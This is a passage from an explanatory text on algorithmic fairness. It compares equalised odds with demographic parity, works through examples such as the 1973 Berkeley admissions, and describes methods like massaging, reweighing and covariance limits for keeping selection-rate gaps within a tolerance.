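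Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. People who would repay then have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but people who would default may have a better chance in one group than in the other.

The ten job applicants show that equal opportunity can hold even when dependence is large. The classifier that accepts everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job accepts all four men and both women whom the employer hired, so the TPR is 100% for both sexes and equal opportunity holds. The classifier also accepts the one man whom the employer rejected and none of the three rejected women, so the FPR is 100% for men and 0% for women, which violates equalised odds. The selection-rate difference is 60 points.

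### How much dependence remains under equalised odds

Everyone a classifier selects has either a favourable or an unfavourable class label. If $b$ is a group's base rate, its selection rate is therefore

$$b \times \text{TPR} + (1 - b) \times \text{FPR}$$

Under equalised odds, the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

$$p_1 - p_2 = (b_1 - b_2)\,\text{TPR} - (b_1 - b_2)\,\text{FPR} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})(b_1 - b_2)$$

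as del Barrio and colleagues show. The factor $b_1 - b_2$ is the dependence in the class labels. The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the classifier tells people with favourable labels from the rest. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds thus reproduces a fraction of the recorded dependence, and the fraction grows as the classifier improves.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, the base rates are 50% and 30%, the TPR is 0.8 and the FPR is 0.2.

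| | Favoured group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable class label | 500 | 300 |
| Selected from these (80%) | 400 | 240 |
| Unfavourable class label | 500 | 700 |
| Selected from these (20%) | 100 | 140 |
| Selected in total | 500 (50%) | 380 (38%) |

The gap is 12 points, or 0.6 times the 20-point difference in base rates. This is within a tolerance of 15 points but exceeds one of 10. The ratio is 0.76, which is below a minimum of 0.8. Equalised odds holds exactly in all three cases, so an auditor cannot infer from it whether a classifier exceeds a tolerance.

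A perfect classifier, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, selects exactly the people with favourable labels. It satisfies equalised odds, but the gap rises to the full 20 points and the ratio falls to 0.6. A poor classifier with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 has a gap of only 4 points. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds meets a tolerance of 10 points only if TPR − FPR is at most 10/20, or 0.5, as with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25. If the base rates differ by less than the tolerance, every classifier that satisfies equalised odds meets the tolerance.

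One can also set a tolerance on equalised odds itself. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) illustrates the best classifier under strict equalised odds and under a version relaxed by 0.05. Even a relaxation this small can considerably change the gap in selection rates. In the example, suppose the favoured group's rates stay at 80% and 20%, and each of the other group's rates can differ from the corresponding one by up to 5 points. If both are 5 points higher, the other group's selection rate is 43% and the gap is 7 points. If both are 5 points lower, the gap is 17 points. A classifier that meets this tolerance on equalised odds could therefore pass a 10-point limit on dependence or fail a 15-point one.

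The gap can also change after a classifier goes into use. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change but the distribution of features among people with the same group and class label does not. The TPR and FPR then stay the same, so equalised odds still holds if it held before, but the selection rates change. If the other group's base rate in the example falls from 30% to 20%, its selection rate drops to 32% and the gap grows to 18 points. The gap passes the 15-point tolerance once the base rate falls below 25%, even though the classifier is unchanged. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier that does better than chance in both groups cannot keep exact demographic parity through such a change unless the shifts in the two groups offset each other.

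### When a classifier can satisfy both criteria

The product of TPR − FPR and the difference in base rates is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) use this in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* to prove that a classifier can satisfy both criteria only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. If the TPR equals the FPR, the prediction is independent of the class label, as it would be if the bank drew lots. Bargh and colleagues point to a similar result by Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) in *Fairness Metrics*, and del Barrio and colleagues had also already derived the condition.

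Bargh and colleagues also start from demographic parity and show its conflict with equalised odds on a graph of TPR against FPR. If the selection rate is fixed at $q$, each group's possible pairs of rates lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the two lines cross only where the TPR and the FPR both equal $q$, which is again no better than a lottery.

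Their example is an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer examination. In its records, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers did. They compare four classifiers. Each cell below lists the figure for experienced workers first.

| Classifier | FPR | TPR | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
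| Equalised odds | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 43%, 34% |
| Equal selection rates and TPR | 10%, 26% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Equal selection rates and FPR | 30%, 30% | 45%, 80% | 35%, 35% |

In each of the last two rows, selection rates are equal, but either the FPR or the TPR differs between the groups. If the bank also keeps the TPR equal, young applicants who would not repay are about two and a half times as likely to be preselected as experienced applicants who would not repay. If it keeps the FPR equal instead, only 45% of the experienced applicants who would repay are preselected, compared with 80% of the young ones.

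Bargh and colleagues conclude that when base rates differ, a decision-maker who needs both criteria has to select at random. This is true if both must be met exactly. With a positive tolerance on dependence, a useful classifier can satisfy equalised odds exactly and stay within the limit. For example, the classifier in the equalised-odds row has a gap of 9.3 points, so it would pass a tolerance of 10 points, although its ratio of 0.78 would narrowly fail a minimum of 0.8. How useful such a classifier can be depends on the size of the tolerance relative to the difference in base rates.

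Bargh and colleagues wrote their paper partly because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends that organisations using profiling check whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. They prove that this check is equivalent to demographic parity. A profile can therefore pass the check even when error rates differ greatly between groups, and it can fail when they are equal. For this reason, they want investigators to find out, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ between groups before interpreting the result.

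Calibration is another criterion that conflicts with equal error rates. It requires that, among people with the same score, the same share of each group have a favourable class label. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that the two criteria can both hold, even approximately, only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

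### Should one rely on the recorded labels?

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and a firm hires 40 from each. It picks 40 qualified people from the first group and 40 people at random from the second, about 20 of whom are qualified. The selection-rate difference is zero, but the true positive rates are 80% and about 40%, and the false positive rates are 0% and about 40%.

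Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that it can later justify rejecting the whole group. They add that something similar apparently happens with job interviews, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether the firms invite the best ones. Even the strictest tolerance on dependence would not expose these practices, but a test of equalised odds would, provided that the class labels correctly record who was qualified.

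The other objection is that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. A lender that lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate it. Hardt and colleagues write that such a classifier "can hardly be considered discriminatory". A bound in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) implies that, with base rates of 50% and 30%, equal selection rates force the two groups' error rates to add up to at least 20 percentage points.

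Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. Under a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify for loans than other non-defaulters did. Under the cut-offs that produced demographic parity, they found it easier. Equal opportunity requires non-defaulters in every group to qualify at the same rate, and in this data it cost the lender less than a quarter of the profit that demographic parity did.

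These arguments assume that the class labels are right. If a classifier copied the employer's decisions about the ten applicants, its TPR would be 100% and its FPR 0% for both sexes, so it would satisfy equalised odds despite a gap of 40 points. If the employer had rejected some of the women because of their sex, those rejections would still count as correct. Equalised odds therefore cannot detect discrimination in the labels, while a tolerance on dependence at least draws attention to the gap. *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* motivates independence with cases where biased decision processes produced the labels.

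How reliable the labels are depends on what they record. Bargh and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that loan repayments are free of discrimination, but perhaps not that past hiring decisions are. A label can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that predicted the health risks of roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care, so less money is spent on them. Only 17.7% of the patients the tool selected for extra care were Black; without the bias, the figure would have been 46.5%. A test of equalised odds with cost as the class label would have compared error rates in predicting cost rather than illness. Hardt and colleagues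 acknowledge that labels may be unreliable or biased, and say that people who know the field need to scrutinise the choice of labels.

Even repayment is a less reliable label than it seems, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ceccon and colleagues list credit, employment and criminal justice among the areas where reliable labels are hard to get and demographic parity is especially relevant. They consider equal opportunity especially important in healthcare, where diagnoses are reasonably accurate and a missed diagnosis does great harm.

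Not needing labels is a smaller advantage than it looks, because dependence measured without them is hard to interpret. A gap of 12 points may come from a classifier that treats repayers alike in both groups, or from one that favours repayers in one group. If a disease is twice as common in one group as in another, equal rates of positive diagnosis mean that doctors are missing sick people in the first group, diagnosing healthy people in the second, or both. Someone who distrusts the labels can reply that a difference in base rates calculated from them cannot justify the gap. Even correct labels do not justify a gap where the law requires independence anyway, as in Kamiran and Calders's mortgage example.

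Equalised odds is probably the better test when the class label records an event that the decision-maker did not control, such as an illness. A limit on dependence is better when the label is itself a decision by someone suspected of discriminating, because equalised odds treats those decisions as correct. Del Barrio and colleagues instead consider demographic parity suitable when bias has distorted people's features, and equalised odds suitable when it has distorted the recorded decision. Their view is hard to reconcile with the fact that an exact copy of a biased decision satisfies equalised odds.

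Neither criterion can show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary lenders. One combines applicants' financial activity with a feature that reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. The other uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay and happens to differ between the groups. The first lender appears to be profiling people by group and the second does not. Yet the class labels, the sensitive attribute and the scores can have exactly the same joint distribution for both lenders. Any test that uses only these three, including equalised odds and the selection-rate difference, then gives the same result for both.

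## When does dependence mislead about discrimination?

Selection rates can differ widely between two groups even when a decision-maker treats them alike, if the groups differ in something that legitimately affects the decision, such as the university course they apply for. The difference can also be zero when the decision-maker treats one group unfairly. This happens when the decision-maker chooses badly within one group, or when opposite gaps in different subgroups cancel out.

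### A gap without unequal treatment

*Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) uses the example of a hypothetical university with 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants and two programmes, medicine and computer science. Medicine is harder to get into, and most of the women apply for it.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
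| Computer science | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| All | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) |

The gap is 12 points, although women and men have the same chance of a place in each programme. Žliobaitė and colleagues call the programme an explanatory attribute, meaning it is related to sex and gives objective information about the outcome.

Setting the acceptable total gap to zero would do harm here. As long as the applicants' preferences stay the same, the university can equalise the overall rates only by favouring women within the programmes. It could, for example, accept 26% of the women and 14% of the men in medicine, and 46% of the women and 34% of the men in computer science, so that 30% of each sex got in. A woman's chance of admission would then be 12 percentage points higher than that of a man applying for the same programme.

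### Splitting the gap into two parts

In another version of the example, the applicants are the same but the university favours men in both programmes.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| All | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) |

The total gap is now 22 points. To find out how much of it the choice of programme explains, Žliobaitė and colleagues first estimate each programme's acceptance rate without bias by averaging the women's and men's rates, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. They then apply these rates to the actual applicants. Women would have had an overall acceptance rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%, and men 36%. This difference of 12 points is the explained part of the gap. The remaining 10 points are unexplained, and they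 call this part "bad discrimination".

In general, let $e$ run over the values of the explanatory attribute, and let $P^*(e)$ be the estimated fair rate for each value. Then

$$P^*(e) = \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid e, \text{men}) + P(\text{accepted} \mid e, \text{women})}{2}$$

$$D_{\text{explained}} = \sum_e \big(P(e \mid \text{men}) - P(e \mid \text{women})\big)\,P^*(e)$$

$$D_{\text{unexplained}} = D_{\text{total}} - D_{\text{explained}}$$

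The averaging assumes a model of how biased people decide. In this model, a committee scores every applicant objectively, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a cut-off. If the men and women applying to a programme are equally able, about as many men get in because of the bonus as women miss out because of the penalty. The fair acceptance rate is therefore roughly halfway between the observed rates for men and women.

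The model also assumes that the university can accept everyone who is good enough. With the averaged rates, medicine would accept 200 people instead of the 170 it accepted. If medicine has only 170 places, equal treatment means accepting 17% of each sex. Computer science, with 430 places, would accept 43% of each. The explained part then rises to 0.6 × (43 − 17) = 15.6 points and the unexplained part falls to 6.4.

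Žliobaitė and colleagues concede that it may be more reasonable to assume a fixed number of places for university admissions, scholarships and jobs, and a fixed cut-off for loans. They still use averages for their university, because the rejected women pull the overall rate for medicine down to 17%. A classifier that learned this rate would treat medicine as more selective than it should be, and most applicants to medicine are women. With fixed places, equal treatment would leave a gap of 15.6 points. But the other 6.4 points are less than the actual bias, since a woman's chance of admission is 10 points lower than a man's in either programme.

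One could also take the men's rates as fair, on the view that the committee wronged the women, or the women's rates, on the view that it favoured the men. Both choices give the same 12 and 10 points here because the bias is equally large in both programmes, but they give different results when it isn't. Suppose computer science accepts 40% of each sex and only medicine is biased, accepting 15% of women and 25% of men. The total gap is then 17 points.

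| Rates taken as fair | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 9 | 8 |
| Average of men's and women's | 12 | 5 |
| All applicants' (fixed places) | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Women's | 15 | 2 |

The 8 points mean that 80 of the 1,000 women missed a place they would have had at the men's rates. The 2 points mean that 20 of the 1,000 men got a place they would not have had at the women's rates. With a tolerance of 5 points on the unexplained gap, the university fails if the gap is calculated with the men's rates and passes with any of the other three sets of rates. Anyone who sets a tolerance must therefore say which rates count as fair.

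### Berkeley, 1973

In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to the 101 graduate departments of the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). With so many applicants, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But when the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues looked at each department separately, they found no general pattern of bias against women, who had tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into.

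Bickel and colleagues, quoted in slides from the University of Oxford, compared this to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh. The fish are all the same size, but the females swim at the small mesh and the males at the large one, so only males get through. The effect is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation between two attributes can disappear or reverse within groups.

The six largest departments show the reversal clearly.

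| Department | Applicants | Women among them | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted about 44% of the men and 30% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an extract from a textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, corrects for the choice of department by averaging the departments' admission rates, weighting each department by its total number of applicants for both men and women. The weighted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

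That lead of four points comes almost entirely from department A, where few women applied and most of them got in. Without department A, both weighted rates are about 33%. For the same reason, the unexplained gap, and so the size of any bias against men, depends heavily on which rates one takes as fair. The gap is practically zero by the men's rates, 3.5 points in favour of women by the averages of Žliobaitė and colleagues, and 7 points in favour of women by the women's rates. None of these figures indicates a bias against women within the departments, so Bickel's main finding holds whichever of these rates one uses.

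### The explanatory attribute may itself result from discrimination

Splitting the gap by department assumes that the choice of department involves no discrimination. But women may have avoided engineering because the engineering departments were known to treat them badly. Or a university might give less money to the departments that women prefer, so that those departments have fewer places. The split would count the effect of either practice as explained, and the unexplained gap could be zero.

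Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They require that the law or an expert in the field choose the explanatory attribute, and that all the bias in the old decisions come directly from sex, not through other attributes. Their results depend heavily on which attribute is chosen. In the US census income file, family relationship explains a large part of the gap between men and women, whereas race explains practically none of it. But the relationship attribute has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it largely records sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave it to lawyers to decide whether relationship can justify a difference in income. They find working hours a more natural reason. The women in the file worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4.

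Courts have rejected explanatory attributes. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a power company required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and Black applicants were less likely to have one. The diploma would have explained much of the racial gap in hiring, and a statistician would have subtracted the explained part from the gap. The US Supreme Court treated that part as discrimination and ruled the requirement unlawful because the company could not show that the jobs called for it.

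Even experts who agree on the data can disagree about which attributes to take into account. When the group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard over its treatment of Asian-American applicants, the economist Peter Arcidiacono analysed the admissions data for the plaintiff. He calculated that an Asian-American man with certain characteristics and a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he had been white. Harvard's economist, David Card, took more attributes into account, including interview results, and the disparity disappeared. Interview results are a good explanation only if the interviewers were fair, which the admissions data alone cannot show.

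Adding explanatory attributes also shrinks the groups that can be compared. Žliobaitė and colleagues point out that with many such attributes, hardly any two people have the same values for all of them. If everyone is unique, no one can be compared, and the measured discrimination vanishes. The researchers suggest sorting people into larger groups of broadly similar individuals, but someone then has to decide what counts as similar.

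### Conditional demographic disparity

One reply is to let statisticians produce the figures and leave the choice of explanatory attribute to the courts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose this in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a study of European Union law. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage is and what might justify it. The authors call this "contextual equality" and consider it a strength of the law. They fear that developers will otherwise choose an arbitrary limit and write it into code, taking the decision away from judges.

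They recommend a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares the disadvantaged group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances among people who have the same explanatory attribute, such as the department they applied to. There is a disparity if the group's share of rejections is larger. In the six Berkeley departments together, women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones. Averaged over departments, weighted by number of applicants, the figures were 40% and 42%. The authors want courts to see these four percentages instead of a verdict of "biased" or "unbiased".

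Within each department, this measure is zero exactly when the selection-rate difference is zero, but like correlation it shrinks when the disadvantaged group is small. With selection rates of 80% and 40%, the disadvantaged group's shares of accepted and rejected applicants differ by 42 percentage points if the groups are equally large, but by only 2.4 points if it makes up 1% of applicants. A court would therefore need to see the selection rates as well.

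The measure also doesn't help to choose the attribute. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to the judge, and they warn against trying every possible combination, because some would show a disparity by chance. Their proposal gives the judge no argument for or against treating a department or a diploma as a fair explanation.

### Asking what causes the gap

Another reply is that dependence is the wrong thing to measure because discrimination depends on cause and effect. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues that criteria using only the joint distribution of the attributes, labels and predictions cannot settle questions of fairness conclusively. Zhang, Wu and Wu similarly argue in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* that existing methods cannot separate the influence of discrimination from all the other influences correlated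 with it.

The remedy begins with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For Berkeley, one arrow runs from sex to admission, and a longer path runs from sex to choice of department to admission. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the effect along particular paths. An analyst counts only the effect along the direct arrow if they consider the choice of department legitimate, and includes the longer path if they hold the university responsible for that choice.

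In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) also consider discrimination that can arise in training. They look for both the direct effect of a sensitive attribute and changes in the influence of other attributes associated with it. For example, if a lender deletes ethnicity and the new classifier gives more weight to postcode than before, they call the extra weight induced discrimination.

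The direct effect has an intuitive meaning. The computer scientist Judea Pearl imagines that all the women at Berkeley keep their choice of department but write "male" on the application form. If nothing else interferes, the change in their admission rate is

$$\sum_d P(d \mid \text{women})\,\big(P(\text{admitted} \mid d, \text{men}) - P(\text{admitted} \mid d, \text{women})\big)$$

This is the unexplained gap if we take the men's rates as fair, so in the six departments it is practically zero. The causal approach thus gives a reason to prefer one set of rates over another, because the men's rates show what would happen to women if the committees took them for men.

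The condition that nothing else interferes is strong. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis that some unrecorded factor might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Ability could be one such factor. Suppose only very able women dare to apply to an engineering department, so that 60 of its 100 female applicants are qualified, compared with 40 of its 100 male applicants. If the department admits 40 qualified applicants of each sex, the admission rates are equal and the unexplained gap is zero, yet the department has rejected a third of the qualified women and none of the qualified men.

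Bhadane and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had given a definite answer for Berkeley that allows for such hidden factors. They use a condition that Pearl derived in 1995. If sex affects admission only through the choice of department, then for every department $d$

$$\max_s P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_s P(d, \text{rejected} \mid s) \le 1$$

where $s$ is either sex. A violation would show that sex has a direct effect, whatever the hidden factors are. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that the condition is as strict as it can be, so any data that satisfy it could have come from a fair process.

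In the six largest departments, the left side never exceeds 0.33. It can exceed 1 only if a department attracts more than half of the applicants of at least one sex. No department at Berkeley came near that, so no decisions by the admissions committees could have pushed it above 1. With a third of each sex applying, a department could have admitted every man and rejected every woman and still have satisfied the condition. The data cannot rule out that the men and women who applied to a department were entirely different sorts of people. The analyst must either assume that there are no important hidden factors or accept that the admissions figures alone do not settle whether there was discrimination.

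### No gap despite unfair treatment

Dependence can also be zero when the treatment is plainly unfair. Dwork and colleagues give three examples, including the firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group. In another, the unfairness is unintended. The most talented students in one community go into science and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of society. An organisation looking for talent recruits finance graduates at the same rate from both groups, so it gets the most talented people from the rest of society but passes over the most talented people in the community. Hiding applicants' group from the recruiter would not help, because the mistake comes from ignoring group membership.

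In the remaining example, a company shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but in the first group it picks people who are likely to be interested, and in the second it picks people who are very unlikely to be. If the advertisement is for a job and the company shows it to 100 people in each group, perhaps 40 apply from the first group and 2 from the second. A tolerance on who sees the advertisement would not detect the problem, and a tolerance on who gets the job would detect it only if it compared the people hired with everyone who could have applied.

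The choice of programme can hide bias as well as create the appearance of it. The university in the earlier example favours men by 10 points in both programmes. If only 25% of the women and 75% of the men apply for medicine, the women's overall admission rate is 0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 35% = 30%, and the men's is 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 45% = 30%. The total gap is zero because most of the women apply to the programme that is easier to get into. If even fewer women applied for medicine, women would appear to be the favoured group. Žliobaitė and colleagues found this reversal in simulated admissions data, where the total gap favoured women while an unexplained gap of about 10 points favoured men.

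The unexplained gap reveals the bias in that case, but it misses gaps in opposite directions. Suppose a firm hires from equal numbers of men and women in two age groups.

| Age | Men hired | Women hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −20 points |
| 40 and over | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | +20 points |
| All | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0 points |

A woman over 40 has half the chance of a man her age. But the total gap is zero, and so is the unexplained gap with age as the explanatory attribute, because the gaps of −20 and +20 points average to zero. The causal measure fails in the same way. Bhadane and colleagues note that the average direct effect can be zero if one department favours men and another favours women. Averaging the gaps without their signs would give 20 points here, but random variation would make that figure positive even for a fair firm.

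An analyst who knows where to look can check each age group. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder case in which nobody knows where to look. Its classifiers can make predictions for people who disclose only some facts about themselves. The authors look for any combination of disclosed facts for which adding a piece of sensitive information changes a person's chance of a favourable decision by more than a tolerance.

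In their small example, the tolerance is 20 points. Disclosing the sensitive attribute alone changes the chance by at most 11 points, and disclosing it on top of all the other facts changes it by at most 17. The classifier therefore passes for the groups as a whole and for people with complete records. But someone who has disclosed one favourable fact has a 64% chance, which falls by more than 22 points, to 41%, if they also disclose the unfavourable value of the sensitive attribute.

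Real data contain vast numbers of such combinations. Choi and colleagues count about 15,000 possible patterns in the Compas data and 23 billion in the German credit data. The largest difference they found in a classifier trained on the Compas data was 42 points, but that pattern covered only 0.02% of people. Another pattern, for married people over 30, had a difference of 19 points and covered 3.3%. They therefore also rank patterns by how much the classifier's probabilities would have to change to bring each one within the tolerance, which favours patterns that have large differences and cover many people. Searching so many groups without mistaking chance for bias is a problem of statistical testing.

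### Which gap should the tolerance limit?

Suppose a regulator sets a tolerance of 5 points in either direction. The results for the invented cases are below, with the unexplained gap calculated under the averaging assumption.

| Case | Total gap | Unexplained gap | Largest gap within a programme or age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| University that treats the sexes alike | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| University that favours men | 22 | 10 | 10 |
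| The same, with few women applying for medicine | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm that turns away older women | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A limit on the total gap alone would fail the only fair decision-maker in the table and pass two unfair ones. A limit on the unexplained gap would judge three of the four cases correctly but miss the firm. A regulator who wants to find out whether a decision-maker treats comparable people alike should therefore apply the tolerance to the gap within each programme or age group that is large enough to give a reliable figure.

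But a regulator who looked only at unexplained gaps would encourage decision-makers to explain away the whole gap. The total gap should therefore have a tolerance too. Exceeding it would not prove unfair treatment, but the decision-maker would have to justify each explanatory attribute before subtracting its share. Similarly, in European law on indirect discrimination, the claimant first shows that a rule puts a group at a disadvantage, and the other side may then argue that the rule serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. The fair university could probably justify its 12-point gap by showing that medicine has fewer places per applicant and that women chose it freely. An employer who demands a diploma for work that does not need one has no such justification, so the whole gap should count against the tolerance for unexplained gaps.

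## How does an algorithm enforce a tolerance, and what does it cost?

To keep the gap between groups' selection rates within a tolerance, a developer can change the classifier's training data, training algorithm or cut-offs. Each approach can narrow the gap greatly, but the gap among new people often differs from the target. Narrowing the gap usually lowers accuracy, at least when accuracy is measured against the recorded labels. If the classifier gives each person a score, accuracy falls only slightly as the first few percentage points of the gap are removed and falls most over the last few.

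### A limit or a penalty

The most direct way to use a tolerance is as a limit on the search for a classifier. Among the classifiers $h$ that a training algorithm can produce, the developer looks for the solution of

$$\min_h \ \text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p_1(h) - p_2(h)| \le \varepsilon$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the selection rates of the favoured group and the other group. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) defines a fair classifier by such a limit and leaves the tolerance to the user. If the most accurate classifier already has a gap below ε, the limit changes nothing and costs nothing.

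The alternative is to add a penalty for dependence to the error:

$$\min_h \ \text{error}(h) + \eta \times \text{dependence}(h)$$

The weight η is the amount of error the developer would accept to remove one unit of dependence. A larger weight generally produces a smaller gap, but no weight guarantees a particular gap, because the result depends on the data. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, trained logistic regressions with a penalty on mutual information. Without the penalty, the gap between men and women was 17.2 points on US census data and 17.1 points on Dutch census data. A weight of 30 reduced the gap to 5.6 points on the US data and 16.1 points on the Dutch data.

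Penalties can also narrow a gap by making the classifier give nearly everyone the same label. At a weight of 30, the US classifier gave the favourable label to only 5% of people, although 23.5% had it in the training data. When Kamishima and colleagues raised the weight above 100, the classifier put everyone in the same class, which made the gap zero but the classifier useless.

If the optimisation problem is convex, meaning roughly that any locally best solution is also the best overall, every limit on the gap corresponds to some penalty weight. The developer doesn't know that weight in advance, but can train classifiers with several weights, measure each one's gap on data not used for training, and keep the most accurate one whose gap is within the tolerance.

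### Repairing the training data

Kamiran and Calders correct the training data and then run an ordinary training algorithm on it. In the variant they call massaging, they change some unfavourable labels in the disadvantaged group to favourable ones, and the same number of favourable labels in the favoured group to unfavourable ones. The total number of favourable labels stays the same. If the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, each pair of changes narrows the gap by $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$. The number of pairs needed to reach a tolerance is therefore

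$$M = (\text{disc} - \varepsilon) \times \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

which for ε = 0 is the formula that Kamiran and Calders give.

The census sample that the Eindhoven group used in 2009 contains 5,421 women and 10,860 men, and the gap between them in the recorded labels is 19.13 points. Changing one pair of labels narrows the gap by about 0.028 points. Closing it completely takes about 692 pairs, or 1,384 labels, 8.5% of the sample. Narrowing it to a tolerance of 5 points takes about 511 pairs.

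To choose which labels to change, Kamiran and Calders first train a classifier on the original data to estimate each person's chance of a favourable label. They then switch the labels of the unfavourably labelled women with the highest chances and the favourably labelled men with the lowest. For the ten job applicants, switching one pair is enough. The woman applied for a job in education and was rejected, although her estimated chance was 40%, compared with 2% for the other two rejected women. The man applied for a job in healthcare and had a chance of 69%, the lowest of the four men hired. Because these two are closest to the border between the classes, changing their labels should disturb the classifier least.

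Kamiran and Calders describe massaging as rather intrusive because it puts false labels into the data. Their alternative, reweighing, keeps the labels but gives some people more weight than others in training. The weight for each combination of group and label is the share it would have under independence divided by its actual share. Hired women would be 30% of the ten applicants under independence but are only 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women each get 0.67, hired men 0.75 and the rejected man 2. With these weights, the two hired women count as three people, as do the four hired men, so both sexes have a selection rate of 60%.

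The same method works for a tolerance above zero. To leave a gap of 20 percentage points, a developer could aim for selection rates of 70% for men and 50% for women, which gives hired women a weight of 1.25 instead of 1.5. If the training algorithm cannot handle weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others in the same proportions. Kamiran and Calders choose these records either at random or by starting with the people closest to the decision boundary, a method they call preferential sampling.

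### Limits inside the training algorithm

A limit on the gap between groups' selection rates is hard to build directly into training. Training algorithms usually improve a classifier through many small adjustments, but a selection rate changes only when someone crosses the cut-off. Most small adjustments leave the gap unchanged, so the algorithm can't tell from them which direction would narrow it.

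Zafar, Gomez Rogriguez and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Fair Classifiers*, therefore limit a substitute. They take each person's signed distance $d_i$ from the border between the classes, which is positive for the people selected, and limit its covariance with the sensitive attribute:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)\,d_i\right| \le c$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for members of the favoured group and 0 for everyone else, and $\bar z$ is its average. In a logistic regression, $d_i$ is a weighted sum of the person's features, so the limit is a linear condition on the weights and the best classifier remains easy to find. The algorithm needs the sensitive attribute only during training.

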